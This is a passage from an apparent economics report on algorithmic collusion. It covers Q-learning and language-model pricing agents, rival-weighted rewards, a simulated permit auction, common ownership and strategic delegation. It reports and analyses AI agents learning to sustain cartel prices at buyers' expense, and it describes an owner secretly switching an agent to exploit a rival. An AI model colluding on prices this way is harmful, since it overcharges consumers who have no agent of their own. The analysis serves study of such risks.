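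When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs keep learning with their new rivals, much of the collusion returned, but only after a very large number of periods. An owner therefore faces a long wait for collusion whether the agent trains in the market or in a simulation.

Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program base its price only on its own previous price, so that it couldn't learn habits tailored to one rival. In some markets, mainly those with high costs, prices stayed about as high with a new rival as in training. But a program that has stopped learning and can't observe its rival's price can't punish a price cut. This is spurious collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition, and it would last only until one owner installed an agent that looked for a better price.

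### When owner profit leads to competition

Collusion among Q-learners that have trained together is more robust than textbook theory might suggest. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The three-seller figure rose to almost 0.75 when the programs experimented more, so part of the fall reflects insufficient training. With two sellers, random swings in demand lowered the index only to between 0.70 and 0.80.

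Large cost differences had a similarly modest effect. When one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's, the index was still 0.71. The higher-cost seller received more than its share of the gains. This helps explain the lower total, because joint profit would be highest if the lower-cost seller took more of the market.

Collusion weakened most when a competitor entered and left at random. The index fell below 0.60, the programs played best replies to each other in fewer than 10% of runs, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Such entry is constant in many online markets, so results from a stable duopoly probably overstate how easily programs learn to enforce a cartel.

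There is therefore a strong case for expecting agents that seek only their owners' profit to collude where a few sellers watch each other's prices, reprice often and run the same learning software against the same rivals for a very long time. Agents that can't remember past prices, or that put almost no weight on the future, normally compete if they experiment enough. So do most agents that meet a rival with different software or a different training history, unless they have a long time to adapt. These exceptions apply to agents that must discover cooperation through prices alone. They are much weaker evidence that an agent will compete if it already knows what a cartel is or can simply propose a price to its rival.

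## What changes when agents are rewarded for joint profit?

Agents that serve only their own owners have to discover by trial and error that undercutting brings retaliation. A designer can skip this step by writing the rival's profit into the agent's reward. Each agent then maximises

own profit + w × rival's profit

which is the earlier objective with the consumer weight θ at 0 and a rival weight w between 0 (owner profit) and 1 (joint profit).

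### How output falls as the weight rises

In the duopoly, both sellers earn the same margin, 90 − q₁ − q₂, on each unit. The first agent therefore maximises (90 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ + w × q₂). Selling an extra unit earns that margin but lowers the price of every other unit by 1. This costs the agent's owner q₁ and the rival q₂, and the agent weights the rival's loss by w. Its best quantity is (90 − (1 + w) × q₂)/2. If both agents use the same w, each sells 90/(3 + w) units.

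| Rival weight | Units each | Price | Profit each | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.25 | 27.7 | 44.6 | 959 | 1,534 |
| 0.5 | 25.7 | 48.6 | 992 | 1,322 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 52 | 1,008 | 1,152 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |

These outcomes would occur even if the market opened only once, because none of them requires memory, patience or a threat. A weight of 0.5 already gives the owners 82% of the extra profit that a full cartel would bring. Raising the weight from 0.75 to 1 adds only 9 to joint profit and costs the buyers 139.5.

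An investigator who chose the wrong benchmark could miss all of this. Two agents with a weight of 0.5 that bring 25.7 units each are in a one-shot equilibrium, because neither can do better by its own objective. The collusion index would be 0 if the investigator used that equilibrium as the competitive benchmark, but it is 0.82 when measured from the equilibrium of agents that serve only their owners.

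### Does caring about the rival make a cartel easier to enforce?

Two agents with a weight w below 1 might still try to hold the full cartel price of 55 by threatening each other, as selfish agents can. If one agent keeps to 22.5 units, the other's best quantity for that period is 33.75 − 11.25w, which improves its own objective by 126.5625 × (1 − w)². At a weight of 0.5, this gain is a quarter of a selfish agent's, and at 1 it is zero.

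One might conclude that moderately weighted agents need much less patience to sustain a cartel. They don't, because the punishment shrinks too. After someone cheats, the sellers go back to competing, but agents with a weight of 0.5 compete at a price of 48.6 instead of 40. Each period of punishment costs the cheat

1,012.5 × (1 + w) × (1 − w)² / (3 + w)²

The factor (1 − w)² appears in both the gain and the loss, so it cancels when we compare them. Cheating doesn't pay if

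δ ≥ (3 + w)² / ((3 + w)² + 8 × (1 + w))

| Rival weight | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126.6 | 112.5 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | 71.2 | 67.4 | 0.514 |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 0.505 |
| 0.75 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The patience agents need to sustain collusion barely changes until the weight reaches 1, at which point they need no threat at all. A partial weight harms buyers mainly by raising the price at which the agents compete, and only slightly by making a cartel more stable.

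Pal and Petrakis derive the same condition in *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* for two firms that own non-controlling shares in each other. If each firm holds a fraction s of the other, its owner keeps 1 − s of its own profit and receives s of the rival's, so the rival's weight is s/(1 − s). In 2018, Renault owned 43% of Nissan, and Nissan owned 15% of Renault. By the same reasoning, Renault's owners would value a dollar of Nissan's profit at about 51 cents of Renault's. Pal and Petrakis also find that unequal stakes can make collusion less stable.

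The small effect on patience depends on the shape of demand. The economist David Malueg showed in 1992 that equal cross-holdings stabilise collusion when demand is a straight line, as it is here, or bends outwards. When demand bends inwards, cross-holdings can make collusion harder to sustain, because the weaker punishment for cheating can outweigh the smaller temptation to cheat.

The result is different if the sellers offer identical products and set prices. Competition then drives the price down to cost at any weight below 1, so punishment still removes all profit. A seller that slightly undercuts the cartel price of 55 takes the whole cartel profit of 2,025 for one period. Its agent gains 1,012.5 × (1 − w) by its own objective and then loses 1,012.5 × (1 + w) in every later period. Collusion is therefore sustainable if δ ≥ (1 − w)/2, a threshold that falls from 0.5 for selfish agents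 to 0.25 at a weight of 0.5. Both agents need a positive weight for the threshold to fall, however. Spiegel and Gilo (2004), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, find that only mutual stakes help identical firms to collude.

### Sharing rewards as a cure for selfishness

Researchers who study cooperation among learning agents use the same method to solve social dilemmas, in which each player's selfish choice leaves everyone worse off. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each agent keeps a share of its own reward and passes the rest to the others. The "self-interest level" is the largest share agents can keep while all still prefer to cooperate. If two agents each keep half, each receives half of their combined reward.

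This measure depends on which quantities the sellers can choose. Suppose each seller in the duopoly can sell only 22.5 or 30 units. A seller that switches to 30 while the other stays at 22.5 gains 112.5, and its rival loses 168.75. The seller no longer benefits from switching once the weight on its rival's profit reaches 112.5/168.75, or two-thirds, so the agents can keep 60% of their own profit and still maintain the cartel outcome. If they can choose any quantity, they can keep only half, because at any weight below 1 a seller benefits from a small enough increase in its quantity. Experiments that offer agents a short list of prices or bids could therefore make a partial weight look more effective than it would be in a real market.

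With more than two agents, it also matters who receives the transfers. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes a three-player dilemma in which players can keep only three-fifths of their rewards if they share evenly, but three-quarters if they choose how much to send to each other player.

In the duopoly, the players' cooperation comes at the buyers' expense. A designer who adds reward sharing because it solved a dilemma elsewhere could accidentally create a cartel.

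### A common goal doesn't tell each agent what to do

At a weight of 1, neither agent has a reason to cheat, but they can still fail to reach the cartel outcome. Any division of 45 units maximises joint profit, so each agent's best quantity is 45 minus the other's quantity. Suppose both start at 30 units and adjust at the same time. Each responds to the other's 30 by cutting back to 15. The price rises to 70, and each responds to the other's 15 by returning to 30. They can repeat this forever, earning 1,800 together each round, the same as two selfish sellers. With any lower weight, the adjustments shrink each round and the agents settle.

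Agents that experiment or adjust one at a time would probably escape the cycle. They might still settle on an uneven division, since a joint-profit agent is rewarded for the total profit, whether its own owner sells 45 units or none.

### The refinery auction

In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) test the effect of the reward directly by simulating two oil refineries that buy permits to pollute. Each refinery earns 20 cents per litre of fuel before paying for permits. The second emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the first for the same output. A regulator caps their combined emissions and sells 15,000 permits in five lots of 3,000. Each lot goes to the higher bidder, who pays the loser's bid. In a single sale of this kind, a selfish bidder can do no better than bid what the lot is worth to it.

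Two Q-learners bid for the refineries. Each sees only how many permits both have won so far and picks one of 170 bids between zero and $8.4 million. Ng and colleagues ran the experiment with three rewards, keeping the random seed and all the learning settings the same. In the table, v is the profit the winner can make from the extra fuel and b is the loser's bid.

| Reward | Winner receives | Loser receives | Profit | Average permit price |
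|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | v − b | 0 | about $9m each | about $100 |
| Shared | v − b | v − b | $19.49m together | $0 |
| Hostile | v − b | −(v − b) | not reported as an average | about $550 |

Individual, shared and hostile reward give the rival's profit weights of 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Their effects differ so much because the loser's bid sets the price. Under individual reward, the loser gets nothing whatever it bids. Under shared reward, it gains a dollar for every dollar it takes off its bid, so it has a reason to bid zero. Under hostile reward, it gains a dollar for every dollar it adds, as long as it still loses.

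The agents with a shared reward learned to take turns. Both bid zero for the first lot, and the auction picked a winner at random. The winner then bid zero again so that the other would win the second lot. After that, the second refinery took one lot and the first refinery took the last two. Ng and colleagues stress that the agents never communicated and could observe only the permit holdings. But each agent's reward included the other refinery's profit, and two real competitors would have to exchange that information.

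### How much did the shared reward add?

Ng and colleagues compare the results with "greedy" bidders that always offer the full value of the next lot. The two bidders earned $3.1 million and $5.3 million and paid $11.2 million for the permits, or about $750 per permit. The individual reward raised joint profit from $8.4 million to about $18 million, and the shared reward added only $1.5 million more. So agents that served only their own owners captured about 87% of the possible gain.

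Greedy bidding is a weak benchmark, though, because a selfish bidder that looked ahead would bid less. The greedy first refinery pays $6.1 million for its first lot, when it could let its rival buy first and face a much lower bid in the next round. We can solve the five auctions backwards from the last, with each refinery bidding what winning is worth to it after allowing for later lots. The two refineries then earn about $16 million together and pay about $220 per permit. Most of the fall in price from the greedy level therefore comes from ordinary strategic bidding. Agents rewarded individually captured a little over half of the remaining gain in profit, although "about $9m each" is too rough to give a precise share.

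The remaining gain is also hard to attribute to an enforced cartel, because the agents remember nothing from one five-lot sale to the next and so can't punish each other in a later sale. A selfish bidder loses no money by bidding low on a lot it won't win, which may be enough to explain why prices fell below $220.

### Who gained and who lost?

In the sample run that Ng and colleagues report for the shared reward, the first refinery made $11.04 million and the second made $8.45 million. Joint profit was higher than with the individual reward, but the second refinery's owner would have done slightly better with the individual reward, which brought in about $9 million.

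Collusion under the shared reward moved all of the permit seller's revenue to the refineries but, unlike the duopoly's cartel, destroyed no value. The refineries won 9,000 and 6,000 permits, as the greedy bidders had, and made the same amount of fuel. The cap fixed the emissions, and Ng and colleagues assume that the refineries are too small to affect the fuel price.

The hostile agents did much worse by this standard. In their sample run, the first refinery bought all 15,000 permits for $10.85 million, including some that cost more than they were worth to it. It paid $1.9 million for the third lot to make $1 million in extra profit, because at a bid of $1.8 million its rival would have won and made $4.3 million. The refineries produced 62 million litres of fuel, compared with 97 million under the shared reward. Even counting the seller's revenue, the total gain was about $12.4 million instead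 of $19.5 million. Rewarding agents for harming each other is therefore a poor way to prevent collusion.

Using one seed makes it easy to attribute the differences to the reward, but we can't tell how much the results would vary by chance. The experiment covers two simple Q-learners in one auction, whose payment rule gives the losing bidder unusual power over the price. It is good evidence that a shared reward can produce collusion without communication, but the size of the effect may differ in ordinary product markets.

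Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found in *Beyond Human Intervention* that Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market collude much less reliably if one stops experimenting before the other. The program that is still learning exploits the one that has settled. They then built a newcomer that uses a neural network, looks back over ten periods and learns from both old and new market data. In one version, its reward also gives weight to the rival's market share.

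This newcomer reached a collusive outcome very quickly against a rival whose strategy no longer changed. However, it could learn from a stable opponent and from data collected before it started, so the rival weight may explain only part of the result. Market share is also a poor substitute for profit, since an agent could increase its rival's share at a price that earned the rival nothing.

### Shareholders who own the competition

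Human managers may have given some weight to rivals' profits for decades, because many investors own shares in several competing companies. The economist Julio Rotemberg argued in 1984 that firms acting for such shareholders would compete less. In the duopoly's cartel, a seller that cheats gains 126.6 and the other loses 253.1. An investor who owns 10% of each would lose about 12.7, and so would prefer both to keep to the cartel.

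In 2000 Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop developed a measure of market concentration that allows for this. The usual index sums the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, which gives 5,000 for two equal sellers and 10,000 for a monopoly. Their version adds points when the firms' owners overlap. In the duopoly their index is 5,000 × (1 + w), so two sellers that maximise joint profit (w = 1) score 10,000, the same as a monopoly.

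Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, applied this idea to American airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same few investment firms. Accounting for common ownership raised measured concentration by ten times the increase that antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. When common ownership on a route rose, ticket prices tended to rise too. The pattern held when Azar and colleagues used only the ownership changes that occurred because two large asset managers combined. This is a useful check because such a deal is unlikely to be a response to ticket prices on particular routes.

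Their finding is still in dispute. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone argue that the correlation comes from the market shares included in the measure, not from who owns the airlines. An airline's share of a route depends partly on its prices, so the measure can move with prices even if ownership has no effect. Azar and colleagues reject the tests behind this criticism.

*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, a later analysis of airline data, found that ticket prices were higher where airlines shared more owners with each other, but lower where they shared more owners with firms in other industries. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, was associated with lower prices. The lower prices would make sense if an investor who also owns hotels, or companies that buy many flights, loses money when tickets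 become expensive. Such an investor has something like a positive consumer weight as well as a rival weight.

Even if shareholders want less competition, their wishes can affect prices only if managers know them and have a reason, such as their pay, to act on them. Much of the doubt about common ownership is about whether this happens. That doubt doesn't apply to a reinforcement learner whose designer writes the rival's profit into its reward, so weak effects among airlines would not show that the same weight on a rival's profit has weak effects on software.

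Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) ran a laboratory experiment that comes closer to the software case. People set prices for identical products, and the firms held equal, non-controlling shares in each other. Participants who played repeatedly with the same partners colluded more when the firms held such shares. Those who met strangers couldn't threaten to retaliate later, yet they also charged more as the shares grew, although theory predicts fierce price competition in that case. Benndorf and Odenkirchen explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. A rival weight of 0.5 halves the gain from undercutting an equal rival, so people who choose imperfectly undercut less. Learning software that still experiments may respond similarly, which would make partial weights more harmful than the one-shot theory of price competition suggests.

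## Would an owner choose an agent that cares about its rivals' profit?

When both agents in the duopoly give the rival's profit the same positive weight, both owners earn more than under competition. But owners usually choose their agents separately. Suppose owner A installs a joint-profit agent, while owner B keeps one that maximises only B's profit. A's agent aims for total sales of 45 units, regardless of which owner sells them. If both owners start at 30 units, A's agent cuts A's output to 15. B's agent responds by expanding to 37.5 units, so A's agent cuts again, to 7.5. This continues until A sells nothing and B sells all 45 units.

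| A's rival weight | B's rival weight | A's units | B's units | Price | A's owner earns | B's owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 46 | 648 | 1,296 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 48.6 | 992 | 992 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 2,025 |
| 1 | 1 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |

The last row assumes that the two joint-profit agents split the output evenly.

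In the fourth row, A's agent has met its objective, because joint profit is at its maximum of 2,025. Buyers still pay 55, so B's selfishness doesn't help them. One joint-profit agent is enough to produce the full cartel price in this market, though its owner would have little reason to keep it.

Choosing an agent's objective is a prisoner's dilemma for the owners. Suppose owners A and B can each give their agent a weight of 0.5 or 0 on the other's profit. If B chooses 0.5, A earns 992 by choosing 0.5 and 1,296 by choosing 0. If B chooses 0, A earns 648 by choosing 0.5 and 900 by choosing 0. Each owner therefore earns more with a selfish agent whatever the other chooses, so both choose 0 and earn 900, although each would earn 992 if both chose 0.5. A shared goal would remove the agents' incentive to cheat, but the owners have an incentive not to give their agents that goal.

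### Why an owner might want an even more aggressive agent

An owner who isn't restricted to weights between 0 and 1 would choose a negative one. If B's agent is selfish, A's best weight is −1, which makes A's agent maximise A's profit minus B's. That agent brings 45 units whatever the rival does, and B's agent does best by cutting back to 22.5. A's owner then earns 1,012.5, as much as in an evenly split cartel, while B's owner earns 506.

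B's owner can reason in the same way. Once both weights are −1/3, neither owner wants to change its agent's weight. Each seller then brings 33.75 units, the price falls to 32.5, and each owner earns 759. With ordinary selfish agents, both owners would have earned more and buyers would have been worse off.

Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner can earn more by hiring a manager whose goal isn't profit alone, because rivals adjust to how that manager behaves. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and separately Steven Sklivas, developed the idea in 1987 for managers whose pay depends on both profit and sales. If each owner in the duopoly can give its agent a bonus for every unit sold, each chooses a bonus of 18 per unit, and each agent sells 36 units. The price falls to 28 and each owner earns 648. Agents told to pursue sales as well as profit can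 therefore compete harder than selfish ones would.

Hadfield and Koh trace the general idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that bargainers can gain by sending someone with different incentives in their place. They note that owners can shape an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human manager's. They call the result a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' rewards and the agents then bargain, and warn that it could become a race to the bottom that destroys surplus. In the duopoly, the same race harms the owners but raises total surplus, because it pushes output closer to the efficient level.

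### Why setting prices reverses the result

The dilemma is different if the sellers set prices and their products aren't identical. In the quantity market, B's agent produces more when A's agent produces less. In a price market, when A's agent charges more, B's most profitable response is usually to charge more too. A's owner then recovers some of the profit lost by raising the price.

The table shows this effect in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market. It lists the one-shot equilibrium for different pairs of weights, calculated from the model's demand formula.

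| A's rival weight | B's rival weight | A's price | B's price | A's owner earns | B's owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.633 | 1.542 | 0.237 | 0.292 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.711 | 1.711 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.850 | 1.634 | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

If B's agent is selfish, A's owner earns more by giving its own agent a weight of 0.5 on the rival's profit than a weight of 0, though B's owner gains even more from this. If B's agent also has a weight of 0.5, A's owner earns 0.307 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.292 with a weight of 0. So a self-interested owner choosing between these two weights would give its agent some concern for the rival's profit.

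The reversal doesn't extend to joint profit. An owner choosing between weights of 0 (selfish) and 1 (joint profit) still faces a prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish agent earns 0.384 against a joint-profit rival and avoids the small loss in the fourth row.

All these results assume that the rival reacts to the agent's objective. If B's agent had to choose once, without knowing that A's agent had changed, A's owner would do best with a weight of 0 in either market. If the agents meet repeatedly, B's agent can learn how A's agent behaves from A's prices or quantities, without reading its instructions. But A's owner must also resist changing the agent later, because once B has raised its price, secretly switching to a selfish agent would earn A more until B noticed.

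### Serving an owner and cooperating with a rival

An agent that does everything its owner wants can still leave the owner worse off than a less obedient one would. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a framework for this problem, in which people, called principals, each delegate to one agent. Control is how well an agent serves its own principal, and cooperation is how well the agents work together. Both depend on alignment (whether preferences match) and capability (how competently the agents pursue their preferences).

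Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment between an agent and its principal by putting their payoffs on a common scale and calculating the distance between them. A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones. They measure an agent's capability by comparing its payoff with the best and worst it could have obtained, given what the other agents did. An agent that responds as well as possible scores 1.

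Sourbut and colleagues open with an example in which two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car gains 6 from the motorway or 2 from the beach road, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and gain 3 each. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent is perfectly aligned and capable, a game's only equilibrium can leave the principals arbitrarily far below the best outcome available to them.

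Their alignment measure can give a joint-profit agent a low score even when two such agents would earn more for each owner. In the duopoly, suppose each seller can bring only 22.5 or 30 units, and the measure weights all four possible outcomes equally and uses straight-line distance. A joint-profit agent's alignment with its owner is then about 0.45, well short of perfect. An owner who tested agents one at a time would therefore reject it, even though two joint-profit agents earn 1,012.5 for each owner, while two perfectly aligned and capable agents earn 900.

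Cooperation between the agents doesn't guarantee a good result for their owners either, because the agents may cooperate on something the owners don't want. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that good outcomes generally require success on all four measures, but they judge outcomes by the principals' welfare. The duopoly's buyers have no agent and so are not principals, which means the cartel price of 55 counts as a complete success by this standard.

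Sourbut and colleagues mostly set aside how owners respond to each other's choice of agent. Those responses create the owners' dilemma, so better scores on the paper's measures wouldn't by themselves remove it.

### Can owners tie their agents' goals together?

Owners who both install joint-profit agents could monitor each other and threaten to return to selfish agents permanently if either defects. An owner who switches to a selfish agent first gains 1,012.5 once, then loses 112.5 in every later period. The threat deters this only if the discount factor is at least 0.9, where a period is the time the other owner takes to notice and replace its agent. Two selfish agents can enforce the same cartel themselves with a discount factor of about 0.53, because neither gives up the whole market to a rival that cheats. An owner who expects selfish agents to learn to collude therefore has little reason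 to take the risk of a joint-profit agent.

Software could also make cooperation conditional from the start. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code and choose their actions accordingly. They cite a 2004 paper in which Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the duopoly, both owners could install a program that sells 22.5 units if the rival's program is identical and 30 otherwise. An owner who installed anything else would face a rival selling 30 units and could earn at most 900, so both would do better keeping the cooperative program.

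If the program simply became selfish when it met a different one, an owner could install an agent with a weight of −1. The program would then cut its output to 22.5 units, and the aggressive owner would earn 1,012.5, the same as under cooperation. Responding with a fixed output of 30 units prevents this. The arrangement also requires proof that the published code is the code in use, which would be hard to provide for a language-model agent because its behaviour also depends on its prompt and the model's internal settings.

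### When one supplier serves both sellers

A shared supplier knows which agent each of its customers uses, so neither owner would need to inspect the other's code. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, cite Harrington's argument that competing firms often get their pricing algorithms from a common intermediary. Such a supplier could offer an agent that brings 22.5 units when the rival's agent comes from the same supplier and 30 otherwise. Each owner would gain 112.5 per period, so the supplier could charge each up to that amount. Iacobucci (2024) notes that competitors who agreed to rely on a particular algorithm would already be breaking the law. However, each owner could also buy the software independently because it is profitable.

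A supplier may coordinate its customers without designing a conditional agent. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models another prisoner's dilemma, in which two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 2r, where r is between 1 and 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If they differ, the low-price seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r.

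The shared model leans towards high prices with a probability called the propensity, and towards low prices otherwise. Each seller receives advice that matches the model's leaning with a probability Cao and Hu call output fidelity. The developer periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results. The propensity rises if high-price advice has brought more profit on average than low-price advice, and falls if it has brought less.

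High prices can survive this process only if output fidelity is above

½ × (1 + √((2 − r)/r))

With r = 1.5, this threshold is about 0.79. When fidelity is below it, the model always ends up favouring low prices. At a fidelity of 0.9, the propensity still falls to zero if it starts below about 0.08. If it starts higher, it settles at about 0.92, and both sellers then charge the high price in 75% of rounds. With perfect fidelity, any starting propensity between 0 and 1 leads to full collusion. Sellers often set the model's randomness close to zero to make its output predictable, and this raises fidelity. Cao and Hu also find that retraining on larger batches of data makes collusion more likely when the initial propensity is high enough, because larger batches reduce the chance that random results push the model back towards low prices.

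High-price advice looks profitable in the data because sellers who receive it usually face a rival who has received it too. But with r = 1.5, a seller who ignored the advice and charged the low price would earn 0.5 more in that round, whatever the rival did, so collusion lasts only if sellers follow the model's advice instead of testing it.

Cao and Hu argue that overriding automated advice is costly, and that partial compliance has the same effect as lower fidelity. A case about hotel-pricing software offers some support for this. Hovenkamp writes in *algorithmic price fixing* that the hotels were free to reject the recommended prices but adopted them most of the time. The assumption about retraining seems less secure. Developers collect user data, but a general-purpose model learns from far more than the profits of two competing sellers.

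In a June revision of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu conclude that using different AI providers pushes the market towards competition. Owners may not want that, however. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) find in a model that firms may accept less accurate predictions in return for the coordination that similar algorithms bring. This trade becomes more attractive when consumers are more sensitive to price.

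Identical agents can also fail to coordinate. *The Symmetry Trap* (2026) examines situations in which each player does best by doing something different from the other. Identically initialised agents may be unable to divide the roles, so both lose. The joint-profit agents that kept switching together between 15 and 30 units had a similar problem.

### Would different models compete harder?

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested mixtures of language models in a four-seller version of Calvano and colleagues' market. Lee used the cheapest models from four providers, told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The collusion index averaged 0.40 when all sellers used the same model and 0.31 in mixed markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive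 than the average single-model market, and that result depends somewhat on the statistical test.

The results for Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's model show what an owner's choice might look like. Four Gemini sellers averaged 0.72 on the index, and four DeepSeek sellers averaged 0.24. When two of each sold in the same market, the Gemini sellers averaged 0.59 and the DeepSeek sellers 0.87. Gemini started at a higher price and kept its prices up, while DeepSeek settled about six cents lower and attracted more customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time.

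Suppose each pair of sellers had one owner. If the rival uses Gemini, the owner does better with DeepSeek (0.87 against 0.72). If the rival uses DeepSeek, the owner does better with Gemini (0.59 against 0.24). This resembles the earlier price example, in which an agent that kept its price high helped its rival most but still benefited its own owner. The result in Lee's experiment did not require any agent to value a rival's profit.

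The comparison is only suggestive, because in Lee's markets two sellers switch models together. Gemini's average of 0.72 is lower than its median of 0.87 because in four runs all the sellers stayed at a price of 3, far above the cartel level. Newer or larger models may rank differently.

### What happens when owners choose how their agents learn?

Owners of reinforcement learners can influence cooperation without changing the reward, by choosing how the software learns. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studies two owners who each choose how often their Q-learner tries a random action. The Q-learners, which have no memory of past actions, then play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma or a pricing duopoly indefinitely. Conjeaud proves that both owners earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium of their choice.

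The proof relies on each owner having the safe option of installing a program that never experiments. If the rival's program does experiment, the non-experimenting program eventually settles on the competitive action and profits whenever the rival cooperates by accident. For example, suppose each seller in the duopoly can bring either the cooperative 22.5 units or the competitive 30. A program that picks at random 10% of the time, and otherwise brings 30 units, brings 22.5 units in 5% of periods. A rival that always brings 30 then earns about 911 on average, slightly more than the competitive 900, while the experimenting seller earns about 897. If neither program experiments, Conjeaud shows that both must still average more than the competitive payoff. Each owner can therefore always secure more than the competitive payoff, so neither would accept less in equilibrium.

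Conjeaud calls all such outcomes collusive, but his proof doesn't show how large the extra profit is. In his simulations, owners choose more experimentation than would maximise their combined profit, which weakens collusion but doesn't eliminate it. A program that experiments more learns sooner that defecting is profitable, and can exploit a slower rival while that rival is still cooperating.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let each owner choose a program's speed of learning, weight on future profit and rate of experimentation. Each setting had ten possible values, which gave an owner 1,000 programs to choose from. The researchers simulated all one million pairs 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each. Only one pair was an equilibrium, and both owners in it chose the same settings. Each program experimented about 28% of the time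 and put a weight of only 0.22 on the next period. Prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level.

Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires designers to choose their settings together, which they consider explicit collusion. Their simulations are good evidence that a self-interested owner may not choose the settings that produce a cartel. But they judged each program by its average profit while learning, so any profit it lost by experimenting counted against it, even if the experiments raised later profits. They also tested only constant rates of experimentation, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs experimented less over time. An owner who could train an agent cheaply in a simulation, or who cared mainly about profits after training, might choose differently.

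Human owners may not behave like either model. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants play firms selling identical products at whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Buyers would pay at most 4. One group set its own prices. Another could hand each game over to an algorithm, and a third could receive the algorithm's recommendations and override them. The algorithm had learned to charge 4, to drop to 1 if the other firm undercut it, and to return to 4 once both firms had charged 1.

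The participants knew that the algorithm could raise their profits. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the game and the group, and more adopted it when they could override it. But fewer used it as they gained experience. By the fifth and last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it.

Undercutting the algorithm reduced a firm's profit if the algorithm later returned to the high price as designed. A firm that charged 3 when the algorithm charged 4 earned 180 in that round and 30 in the next, when both charged 1. Its total was 210, compared with 240 for two rounds of cooperation. Participants undercut anyway, and those who could override the recommendations often did. Normann and colleagues identify both as reasons why prices fell and adoption declined. In this experiment, the algorithm could sustain a cartel with a copy of itself,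 but it made the market more competitive once people could decide whether to use it.

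## What happens in financial markets, where one trader's gain is another's loss?

The duopoly's cartel destroys value because the sellers stop making units that buyers want. Traders who exchange an existing asset don't make anything, so whatever one gains on a trade, somebody else loses. Collusion between such traders mostly moves money between accounts, and an agent that maximises total wealth may have no reason to avoid it.

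### Trading on private information

The standard model of informed trading comes from a 1985 paper by the economist Albert Kyle. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a version with two informed traders. Each period has five steps:

1. The asset takes a value v, measured from its average, so v is positive when the asset is worth more than usual. Only the informed traders learn v.
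2. Each informed trader orders β × v units, which means buying if v is positive and selling if it is negative. The number β is the trader's intensity.
3. Noise traders, whose reasons for trading have nothing to do with the asset's value, add a random order u.
4. A market maker sees the total order but not who placed it. It sets the price, also measured from the average, at λ × the total order and takes the other side of every trade. The number λ is the price impact, or how far one more unit moves the price.
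5. The asset pays out its value, and each informed trader earns (v − price) × its order.

The market maker raises the price when total buying is heavy, because that suggests the informed traders have good news. An informed trader therefore faces the same trade-off as a seller in the duopoly. A larger order earns the margin on more units but shrinks the margin on all of them.

Suppose v and u both have a standard deviation of 1. In competition, the price impact λ is then about 0.47. If one trader's intensity is β₂, the other's best response is (1/λ − β₂)/2, so in equilibrium each trader chooses 0.71. A cartel facing the same price impact would have each trader choose 0.53, and each would earn 9/8 of its competitive profit. The duopoly's cartel also earned each owner 9/8 of the competitive profit (1,012.5 against 900), because the two problems are mathematically the same when the price impact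 is fixed.

However, a market maker that learns from past trades won't leave the price impact at 0.47. When informed traders hold back, each unit they order reflects a larger difference in value, so the market maker moves the price further per unit. The table shows average gains per period, calculated from the model.

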